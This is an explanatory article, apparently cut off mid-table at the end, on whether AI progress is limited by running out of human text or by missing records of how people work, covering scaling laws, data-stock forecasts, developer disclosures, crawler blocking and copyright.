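# Is AI progress limited by a shortage of training data or by missing kinds of data?

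## How AI training uses data, and what a shortage would mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. The chatbots and coding assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors run on such models. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them with more computing power on more data. Developers can get more computing power mostly by spending more money, but they may not be able to get more data that way, and researchers disagree about whether data now limits progress. Some think the stock of human writing is nearly used up. Others think the real gap is in records of how people do their work, most of which nobody ever made. Still others expect better learning methods to make either shortage a minor problem.

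### What each stage of training consumes

Training starts with pretraining, which uses by far the most text. The text is split into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model gives the actual next token a slightly higher probability. This happens trillions of times. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next, so almost any raw text can be used, including web pages, books and computer code. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published figures.

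A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it on many demonstrations, each pairing a request with a good response. The training process barely changes, but each example now has to show the behaviour the developer wants, and a person or a program has to write it. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the Epoch AI table lists about 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The model's fine-tuning data consisted of public collections of instructions and more than 25 million synthetic examples, meaning examples written by a program.

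In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a verifier checks whether the attempt succeeded, and the training program adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. For example, the task might be to repair faulty software, and the verifier might be a set of tests that the repaired software must pass. The model can generate a great many attempts at a single task. The developer has to supply the task and the verifier, but no example answers. A company could therefore run out of new web pages and still have plenty of material for RL, or the other way round.

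### The scaling law

For pretraining there is a formula that connects data to results. Its best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

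Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) interpret the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the loss that remains however large the model is, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the loss added when a model has trained on too little text, and it shrinks as D grows.

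A worked example helps show why computing power and data have to grow together. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula as E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues had tested the formula by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the new constants, Chinchilla's size term is about 0.081 and its data term about 0.075, which puts the model roughly 0.157 above the floor.

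Suppose a developer has a hundred times as much compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run). If all of it goes into a bigger model trained on the same text, the gap to the floor falls from 0.157 to about 0.092. If the model and the data set each grow tenfold instead, the gap falls to about 0.069. Even an infinitely large model trained on the original 1.4 trillion tokens would stay 0.075 above the floor, a larger gap than if both grew tenfold. These figures extrapolate a fitted curve well beyond the training runs it was based on, and the estimate of B is especially imprecise, but small errors in the figures wouldn't change which option is better.

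The data term also shrinks slowly. With β at 0.366, halving it takes between six and seven times as many tokens.

Using the formula to choose a model size and an amount of data also requires knowing how much compute training takes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that, for a given C, loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C ≈ 120N².

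A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use about 13 times the compute Epoch AI lists for Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives N ≈ 2 trillion parameters, and twenty times that is D ≈ 41 trillion tokens, or about 300 million books of 100,000 words each. Because N and D both grow with the square root of C, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the tokens, or about 410 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues project similar growth, from 21.2 trillion tokens for a model with one trillion parameters to 216.2 trillion for one ten times larger, which uses about a hundred times the compute. The first point of dispute is whether that much usable human text exists.

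### What became of the rule of 20

The rule was a surprise in 2022 because earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times the tokens. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase in compute would require little more than three times the text, and a data shortage would be a distant worry. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

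Researchers later found mistakes in the original paper, but the rule still held. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published for the formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the rest of the paper. The fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the corrected fit again gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They re-ran the fit under three interpretations of those counts and got a ratio of around 20 each time.

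Developers nonetheless moved away from the rule, because it only shows how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. A company also has to run the model for its customers, and a smaller model costs less per answer. The company can therefore save money by overtraining, which means training a small model on far more tokens than the rule prescribes. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied this for models that try a question several times. They fitted curves to 106 models and found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was far above 20 when they counted the compute for repeated answers as well as for training. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so their forecasts for the largest systems are extrapolations.

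Overtraining wastes some training compute, but not a ruinous amount. The post *on ai scaling*, from the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a rule of thumb that training on ten times too many tokens per parameter wastes about half the compute. The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply a slightly smaller loss for Llama 3-70B, which was trained on about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

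Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters, the active ones, to process each token. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI. The ratios for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are calculated from sizes reported by ForkLog, a news site, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives the same token count.

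| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | over 32 trillion | about 20 | about 650 |

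The 20s in the fourth column are something of a coincidence. Compute depends on the active parameters, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the amount of training text per active parameter has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022 for models whose parameters anyone can download. The companies behind the strongest closed models mostly don't publish such figures.

At 400 tokens per active parameter, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the worked example would process about 180 trillion tokens, not 41 trillion. The smaller number is probably a low estimate of what a developer would want. It is also a count of tokens processed, and the formula assumes that every one of them is new, as Lovelace and colleagues point out. In practice, developers can train on the same text more than once, up to a point.

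### Trajectories

D measures only the number of tokens, so a trillion tokens of recipes and a trillion tokens of physics give the same D. But some of the disagreement about data is about what the tokens contain, especially whether they contain trajectories.

A trajectory is the complete record of a multi-step task, including each observation, each action and its effect, and the outcome. Suppose the checkout page of an online shop is failing, and the engineer on duty finds timeouts in the error log. She suspects the previous evening's software update and reverses it, but the failures continue. She then checks the database, finds every connection occupied, traces them to a scheduled reporting job, and stops the job. The failures end. She caps the number of connections such a job may use and watches the graphs. The trajectory contains all these steps in order, including her wrong guess about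 the update, along with every command she typed and what was on her screen at each point.

At most, the company publishes a paragraph online two days after the outage, explaining that a scheduled job exhausted the database connections, that the checkout was down for forty minutes, and that it has set a limit. A model can learn from a thousand such paragraphs that scheduled jobs exhaust connections, but it can learn much less about where to look first or when to give up a theory that isn't working.

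The difference has become more important because developers now want models that do tasks rather than just describe them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects of their actions and use that feedback to adapt. A trajectory is a record of this process. Trajectories produced by people can serve as demonstrations for fine-tuning, and every attempt in RL produces a new trajectory.

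### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can describe quite different situations. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three of them in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and credits the division to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means that the developer needs more of the kinds of data it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more RL coding tasks of the same difficulty. The scaling law describes this kind of shortage.

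In a shortage of quality, the data set contains examples of the skill, but they aren't good enough. Forethought's examples of better data include expert-curated, step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems and harder coding tasks for RL. Removing bad text also improves quality. Quality shifts the scaling law somewhat. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bi and colleagues that a model needs fewer tokens per parameter when the text is better.

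A data set lacks coverage when it doesn't show some knowledge or skill at all. Forethought mentions operating machines in a factory, and building a financial model in Excel when the existing data contains only finished spreadsheets. The engineer's night is another example. Ten times as many incident reports would add quantity, and better-written ones would add quality, but neither would add her wrong guess to the data set.

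The line between quality and coverage is somewhat blurry. Forethought treats an expert's step-by-step maths solution as a matter of quality and an expert's step-by-step spreadsheet as a matter of coverage. The only difference is that the training data already contains some worked maths solutions. The distinction is still useful because developers can improve quality by filtering the data they have, but filtering can't supply records that nobody made.

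### What it means for data to limit progress

People who call data the bottleneck often mean that it is the binding constraint, the input whose increase would speed progress most if the other inputs stayed the same. Lovelace and colleagues make this kind of claim when they write that data has replaced compute as the bottleneck. This could be true even while progress continues at a good pace, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. It helps to ask whether the speaker means that progress will stop, slow down or become more expensive.

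The scaling law doesn't quite predict a halt, meaning a point where no affordable step brings further improvement. If text ran out at 41 trillion tokens, the model in the worked example would sit about 0.047 above the floor, and enlarging it without limit would still remove about half of that gap, at a steeply rising cost. This probably overstates the benefit of enlarging the model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, held the amount of unique text fixed and varied the size of the model, up to 1.4 billion parameters. They found that the penalty for scarce text grew with the model, whereas the scaling law implies that it is the same at every size.

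A slowdown means that progress continues but takes longer than it would with ample data. Forethought thinks this has already happened in pretraining. In its view, the limited supply of good web text was a reason for progress to slow in 2025, but new techniques, including RL, compensated and kept up the overall pace. This is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and the essay includes no measurement to support it. Still, because new techniques can compensate for a data shortage, a steady pace of progress can't by itself rule one out.

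The mildest reading of a shortage is that data becomes more expensive, or that developers use something else in its place. Xu and colleagues give a small example of substituting compute for data. They trained a model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens blanked out. This took extra compute but no new text, and they estimate that it helped about as much as having 1.3 times the unique data. But they measured that on sets of 200 to 400 million tokens, and the run in the worked example would need about a hundred thousand times more.

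## The view that human-written text is running out

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that AI had reached peak data, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. The next month Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, said that AI companies had used up practically all of human knowledge during 2024. Taken literally, both claims were premature. DeepSeek-V3, released the same month as Sutskever's talk, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the largest model of the next generation.

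A better argument compares growth rates. People add text to the web slowly, while developers have been more than doubling their training sets every year, so demand catches up with the stock before long, however large it is. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) quantified this argument in *Will we run out of data?*, and journalists and researchers still usually cite their forecast. They revised the paper heavily in 2024, and the figures below come from the revision.

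### Estimating the stock of text

Nobody has counted the text on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues started by estimating the number of pages in Google's index. They picked 100 words, some common and some rare, measured the share of pages containing each one in a large sample of the web, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also 250 billion, but the estimates varied so much that the 95% range runs from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

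The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training sets draw from. At four bytes per token, that is 1,750 tokens a page, or about 440 trillion tokens for the whole index. The published median is slightly higher, at 510 trillion, because the researchers ran a simulation with a range of values for every input. They estimate that Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens, and that everything people have ever put online, including what search engines can't reach, comes to about 3,100 trillion.

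Much of this text is useless for training. When researchers discarded more and more of a web crawl and trained models on the rest, one of the best results came from keeping a tenth of it. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40%, which leaves about 100 trillion tokens. They then allowed for repetition, since a model still learns something from a text the second and third time. In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) say that this multiplies the stock by two to five. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

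The 300 trillion figure therefore measures how much training the text can support, not how many different tokens of good text exist.

The original version of the paper estimated the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. It assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold, and allowing for repeated training on the same text raised it again. The estimate grew about thirtyfold in two years, though hardly any of the increase came from new writing, and better filtering could raise it further.

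### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by fitting a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, whose training sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year. The largest sets in 2024 typically held around 10 trillion tokens. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring them to about 330 trillion tokens, which is roughly the effective stock.

A trend like this can only last if computing power keeps up, so the researchers made a second projection from compute. The rule of 20 and C ≈ 6ND together give:

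D = √(20C/6)

For C they used a forecast of the largest training run in each future year. The forecast follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then flattens, because chips, electricity and money become harder to find. They gave the two projections equal weight. The median date for full use of the stock was 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many as the run in the earlier worked example.

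The stock of text is highly uncertain, but this has little effect on the date when it is projected to run out. Demand grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, or tenfold in a little over two and a half years, so if the true stock were ten times the estimate, the date would move by less than three years. This is the most convincing part of the argument. The argument's weak point is the growth rate, because the date could move by decades if developers stop multiplying the size of their training sets each year.

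The dates also assume that developers follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which they mostly don't. Training on five times as many tokens per parameter with the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. That is roughly one year's growth in training data, so it moves the median from 2028 to 2027.

To see how far overtraining might go, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that sells access to its model, with customers who buy more when the model gets better or cheaper. The most profitable amount of overtraining ranged from almost none to about a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that hundredfold overtraining, which takes ten times the text, would have used up the stock in 2025.

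Progress wouldn't stop on that date, because developers could still make their models larger. The researchers calculate that enlarging a model while holding its training data at 300 trillion tokens could bring the same improvement as increasing compute up to a hundredfold with unlimited text. But achieving that improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and the gains would level off after three to six years.

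### What developers have disclosed

Figures that developers have published since the revision allow a partial test of the forecast. Most of those in the table come from the developers' own reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4*, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Alibaba's report on Qwen3, and NVIDIA's page for its Nemotron model. The figure for Meta's Llama 4 Scout comes from *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, a table of developers' statements, and the amount of synthetic text for Trinity Large comes from VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*.

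| Model | Developer | Released | Pretraining tokens | Text written by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion, including images and video | not stated |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | about 36 trillion | some |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | some |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | early 2026 | 17 trillion | over 8 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 33 trillion | not stated |
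| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June 2026 | 30 trillion | none knowingly |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | NVIDIA | 2026 | over 20 trillion | some |

If training sets had grown 2.4 times a year from 10 or 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached roughly 60 to 90 trillion by 2026. All the disclosed sets are far smaller. DeepSeek's training set grew about 1.8 times a year between V3 and V4. The disclosed totals also overstate how much human writing was used, since nearly half of Trinity Large's tokens may be synthetic.

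A shortage of good text could explain the slower growth, but developers may also have found better uses for their compute, such as reinforcement learning. The largest training sets may also belong to companies that don't disclose their size. OpenAI and Google gave no data sizes for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues based their guess of about 13 trillion tokens on estimates of the compute. OpenAI also didn't disclose the size of the training set for o1, its first reasoning model.

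OpenAI has said that training gpt-oss-120b, a model it released for download in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The model has only about 5 billion active parameters, so at ordinary chip efficiency that much computing would be enough to train it on roughly 100 trillion tokens, if nearly all of it went into pretraining. No one outside the company knows how many of those tokens were distinct or how many came from people.

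Even developers that publish a total for their training data rarely say what the data contains. DeepSeek says it uses public and licensed data, but The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the V4 report names no specific data sets or licence sources. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed the training data for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the successor to K2, as undisclosed at launch.

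### Raw text and usable text

Some public collections are large enough to suggest that a shortage isn't near, but filtering can remove most of their text. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) cites DCLM-Pool, a public data set of more than 240 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. DCLM-Pool is unfiltered text from Common Crawl, and the researchers who built it kept only about 4 trillion tokens for their own filtered training set.

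Microsoft AI describes how it removes the rest. Its programs strip menus, footers and sidebars from each page, then delete exact copies and near-copies. They also delete pages that websites generate from templates, such as thousands of calculator pages that differ only in their numbers. Another program looks for texts that different people wrote independently but teach the same thing, such as student solutions to a standard programming exercise, and keeps only a few of each. Classifiers then sort the remaining text by quality, subject and educational level.

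After all this, Microsoft had 29.2 trillion unique tokens, under a third of the 100 trillion that the Epoch AI estimate implies, although looser filters would have kept more. Microsoft also published how much of each kind of data it had and how much it used, which few other companies have done.

| Kind of text | Different tokens available (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Average number of passes |
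|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs from the web | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Microsoft trained on its mathematics more than five times over, but left almost half of its general web text and nearly all of its text in other languages unused. It still had text left, but too little of the kind it most wanted, so it repeated good mathematics rather than use more ordinary web pages.

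These figures are stronger evidence of a shortage than the worldwide estimate. Microsoft allows at most eight passes over any data set. If its next training run were 2.4 times as long, with the same mixture and no new text, it would go through the mathematics almost 13 times, and the code and science about five times each. Another increase of that size would take code and science past 12 passes as well. Together, mathematics, code and science make up three quarters of the mixture. Microsoft could change the mixture or find more text, but it would have to do so within about two years.

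Larger models may also need more varied text than small ones do. In an earlier project, Microsoft trained two models on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra science text and one with extra code. The science-heavy mixture had looked better for science in small trials, and it led early in the large runs too, but midway through, the code-heavy model overtook it on the same science test. Microsoft suspects the cause was two high-quality but repetitive sources in the science-heavy mixture. This is only a hypothesis about a single pair of runs, but it suggests that some text that is useful for training a small model is much less useful for a large one.

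### Blocked sites, licences and machine-written pages

Some good text is also becoming harder to get. Most websites have a file called robots.txt, in which the owner lists which crawlers may collect its pages. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT that audits AI data sets, examined these restrictions for three widely used training sets. Among the best and most heavily used web sources, the share of tokens closed to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024, Nicola Jones reported in Nature that December.

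The file is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it, though Microsoft says its crawler complies. Some site owners have since gained stronger ways to enforce their restrictions. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

By the forecast's arithmetic, if every developer lost a third of the stock, demand would reach the limit only about half a year sooner. Older crawls also still contain many pages that their owners have since closed to crawlers. The loss matters more for data quality, because many of the best sites block crawlers, and for recent events, which older crawls don't cover.

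Copyright law can also make text expensive. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital filed a similar suit the following April. AI companies reply that training on published text is fair use, and compare it to a person reading. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, because it had downloaded them from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't.

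For the richest companies, copyright mostly raises the cost of text. A trillion tokens would cost more than $20 billion at $3,000 a book, the price paid to settle a piracy case, but a company that buys books in the ordinary way pays far less. Large developers can also license text, as Microsoft and DeepSeek both report doing. Longpre told Nature that such deals would hurt academic researchers most, since they don't have the money.

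The web also keeps growing, but models write an increasing share of the new text. DeepSeek filters out pages that programs have generated in bulk, to avoid model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing. Microsoft also tries to remove AI-written text from its collection. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to grow by 0% to 10% a year. If much of the new text is machine-written and developers discard it, the stock of human writing grows more slowly than the web. A later section covers synthetic text that developers make on purpose.

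### Chinese text

The shortage should appear sooner in languages with less text online. Stan reported in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (August 2026) that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. The figures come from W3Techs, a company that surveys websites.

If Chinese had the same 1.3% share of the 100 trillion usable tokens, the open web would contain about 1.3 trillion tokens of good Chinese text, less than Chinchilla was trained on in 2022. The true number is probably higher. W3Techs counts websites, not tokens, and such counts vary widely. The estimates that Villalobos and colleagues collected for English range from about 20% to 59% of the web.

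People publish much Chinese writing inside apps such as Tencent's WeChat and ByteDance's Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, rather than on the open web. According to Stan, these platforms don't share their data with outside developers, who have to rely on lower-quality sources, and Chinese publishers have started to ban AI training on their work. A company like DeepSeek therefore faces a shortage that its competitors Tencent and ByteDance may not.

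Chinese developers have so far got around this by training on other languages too. DeepSeek built a larger multilingual collection for V4 and trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, many times what the open Chinese web could supply by the estimate above. But a model can't easily learn from English text what people have written down only in Chinese, for example about local law or regional history.

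In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated national data sets for AI training by 2028. The plan covers manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. In most of these fields, the useful data may never have been on the web in any language, so the plan seems aimed at missing kinds of data at least as much as at the shortage of Chinese text.

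### Text and recordings outside the estimate

The usual objection to the forecast is that it counts only public text, and people write far more in private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook alone holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, that closed platforms together hold roughly a quadrillion (1,000 trillion), and that messaging apps hold about another quadrillion. They calculate that using all this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

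They also doubt that developers could use most of it. Users didn't write their messages for AI training, and taking the messages would violate users' privacy. Competing companies own different parts of the data, so no single developer could train on all of it. A typical chat message is only a few words long and is probably less useful for training than a web page.

The point about access applies less to companies that own the platforms. Nature reports that several social-media firms train on material from their own services. Others have ruled this out, including Zoom, whose terms say it won't train AI on customers' content. Private business records could be more valuable than chat, and some developers now buy them, as a later section describes.

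Video is the other large reserve. People upload more than 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, about a trillion seconds a year. Villalobos and colleagues count each second as 30 tokens of text and estimate that ten years of YouTube contains 100 trillion tokens, and all the video on the web about 1,350 trillion. Their stated assumptions actually give totals about three times as large. Even the larger total for the web, about 4,000 trillion, would delay the shortage by only about two and a half years at the forecast's rate of growth. Thirty tokens a second is also a high estimate if most of what a language model can learn from a video is in the speech. People speak at no more than four or five tokens a second, so ten years of YouTube would yield only about 50 trillion tokens of transcript even if someone were talking the whole time.

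Printed books look more promising for quality than for quantity. Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. At 100,000 words each, they would contain roughly 17 trillion tokens, about half of one large training run in 2026. Microsoft's collection of books and journals holds 0.6 trillion, so Microsoft, at least, has yet to use most of this text. In the Anthropic case, the judge held that a company may buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. A developer with enough money and time could therefore multiply its supply of edited prose several times.

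Paying people to write new text is much less practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Finally, scientific instruments in astronomy and genomics generate the equivalent of about 10¹⁸ tokens, a thousand times the stock of text. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li has argued that people who worry about running out of data overlook the untapped information in fields such as health care and the environment. But much of the astronomical and genomic data is repetitive or noisy, and nobody has shown that it makes a language model better at anything outside those fields. Pablo Villalobos told Nature he wasn't "very hopeful about that approach".

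## The view that whole kinds of data are missing

Almost every reserve described so far, from web pages to YouTube, consists of things that people chose to write down or film. Some researchers think a shortage of such data limits AI less than the lack of data on what nobody recorded, especially how people do their work.

Will Depue (2026), in *A Stargate for Data*, makes the boldest version of this argument. Depue is an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI. Stargate is OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, and he wants people to collect data on a similar scale. His argument runs roughly as follows:

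1. Present methods, meaning pretraining and RL, are good enough to automate most knowledge work, given more compute and small improvements in algorithms.
2. Models do badly mostly where the web has little to teach them, because the data is private, expensive, undigitised or nonexistent.
3. Much of what workers know falls into this gap. Organisations run on tacit knowledge, which people use without ever putting it into words, and on procedures that nobody documented.
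4. Developers can therefore automate the economy only as fast as they can collect data about it.

Depue also thinks quantity is a problem. He accepts the estimate of about 300 trillion usable tokens and says developers are running short of hard RL tasks too. But he calls coverage the binding constraint. He expects developers to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If present methods weren't good enough, models would still fail after someone had collected the records. Collecting more data also wouldn't fix models' weaknesses if sparse data weren't the cause.

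### Whether present methods are enough

Depue's confidence comes mainly from software and mathematics, where pretraining on plentiful text, followed by RL on checkable problems, has worked very well. He compares the rest of the economy to chess, which engines play well without the general intelligence people once assumed it required. He expects machines to do most other work without it too, with physical work about three years behind.

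The chess comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying any human games. A program can use the rules of chess to generate as many games as it needs and determine who won each one. So chess shows that a fairly narrow method can be enough, but also that a shortage of human records sometimes doesn't matter. It is much less clear whether accounting or nursing resembles chess in this way.

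Depue admits that present methods are wasteful with data. A person can learn a new subject from one textbook, while a model may need the equivalent of hundreds. Someone may find a far more efficient method, but Depue doesn't want to plan around a discovery nobody can predict. He adds that even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

That last point is true, but developers may not have to collect the data in advance. A new employee also arrives without any record of how the company works, and learns by asking, watching and making mistakes. One reader of the essay suggested in a comment that models could learn the same way inside the customer's company, without sending anything back to the developer. Current models do little of this. If they could do it well, the missing records would matter much less to developers.

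### Thin data or hard checking

The claim that models are weak at tasks that have little data on the web is hard to test, because software differs from most other work in several ways. Public code is plentiful, programs are easy to check, and AI companies have spent heavily on making their models better at coding. Any of these could explain why models are better at programming than at accounting.

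Depue is sure that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software if the training data covered those fields as well as it covers code. Nobody has tested this. He also attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to carefully targeted text and RL tasks, with research teams assigned to the work. His account is informed, but it doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the teams.

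Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, told Fortune that models have improved fastest where results are easy to check, as with mathematical proofs (Roytburg 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). He said AI companies put billions of dollars into such tasks, while AI has made little progress on work that is harder to verify. He gave research as an example, saying that models are bad at proposing experiments and at recognising which results are important.

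An engineer at Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI, reaches a similar conclusion about keeping online services running. *A world model for operations* (2026) contrasts this work with coding, where a machine can easily run the tests a million times. An operator's decision can be right when it is made and wrong ten minutes later, and the first sign of a mistake is often the next outage. Developers therefore have no easy way to score a model's decisions during training.

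The two explanations lead to different predictions. If models struggle because data is scarce, they should do badly on obscure subjects even when the answers are easy to check, and good records should fix the problem. If they struggle because answers are hard to check, they should also do badly on some well-documented subjects, and good records alone should help less. Law could be a useful test, since courts publish huge numbers of judgments but no program can reliably decide whether a piece of legal advice was sound.

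Depue can reply that a field with no verifier is also poorly covered, because he counts RL tasks and environments as data as well as text. This broad definition makes his premise easier to defend but less useful as a guide to what developers should buy. A company could film its accountants for a year and still have no automatic way to tell good judgement from bad. Models probably lack something in these fields, but it remains unproven that they mainly lack recordings of people at work.

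### Why people publish results and not processes

The strongest part of the argument is the claim that much working knowledge never reached the web. People publish results that somebody wants, such as working software or a finished spreadsheet. Hardly anyone wants to read about the forty minutes when the spreadsheet's formula gave the wrong total. Recording such failures also takes effort, and it may embarrass the author or help a competitor.

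Companies collect some data about how their staff work, but it usually leaves out what a model would need. *My favorite developer productivity research method that nobody uses*, a post on a blog about software reliability, notes that much software work is hard for other people to see. Companies can automatically collect some measurements as developers work, but these contain very little detail and don't show what difficulties the developers faced.

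Reliability engineers are more used than most to writing up what went wrong, and even they find it a chore. *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, on the same blog, describes how tedious it is to gather the facts for a good incident report. It also quotes a satirical sales pitch in which nobody at the company has any reason to read the finished report.

Even a developer that pays for real work may get mostly finished work, with little record of how it was done. In January 2026 Liberal.gr, in *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία*, relayed a Wired report that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a training-data company, were asking contractors to upload work from their past and present jobs. The companies wanted a description of the task and the actual file, such as a Word document, a spreadsheet or a code repository. Such files could give a model examples of many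 more kinds of work, but a finished spreadsheet doesn't show how someone built it.

The checkout outage described earlier shows how much a published result leaves out. A complete trajectory would add the following to the company's one-paragraph report.

| Part of the trajectory | In the checkout outage | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| False start | The engineer blames the software update and reverses it | Which reasonable guesses turn out to be wrong |
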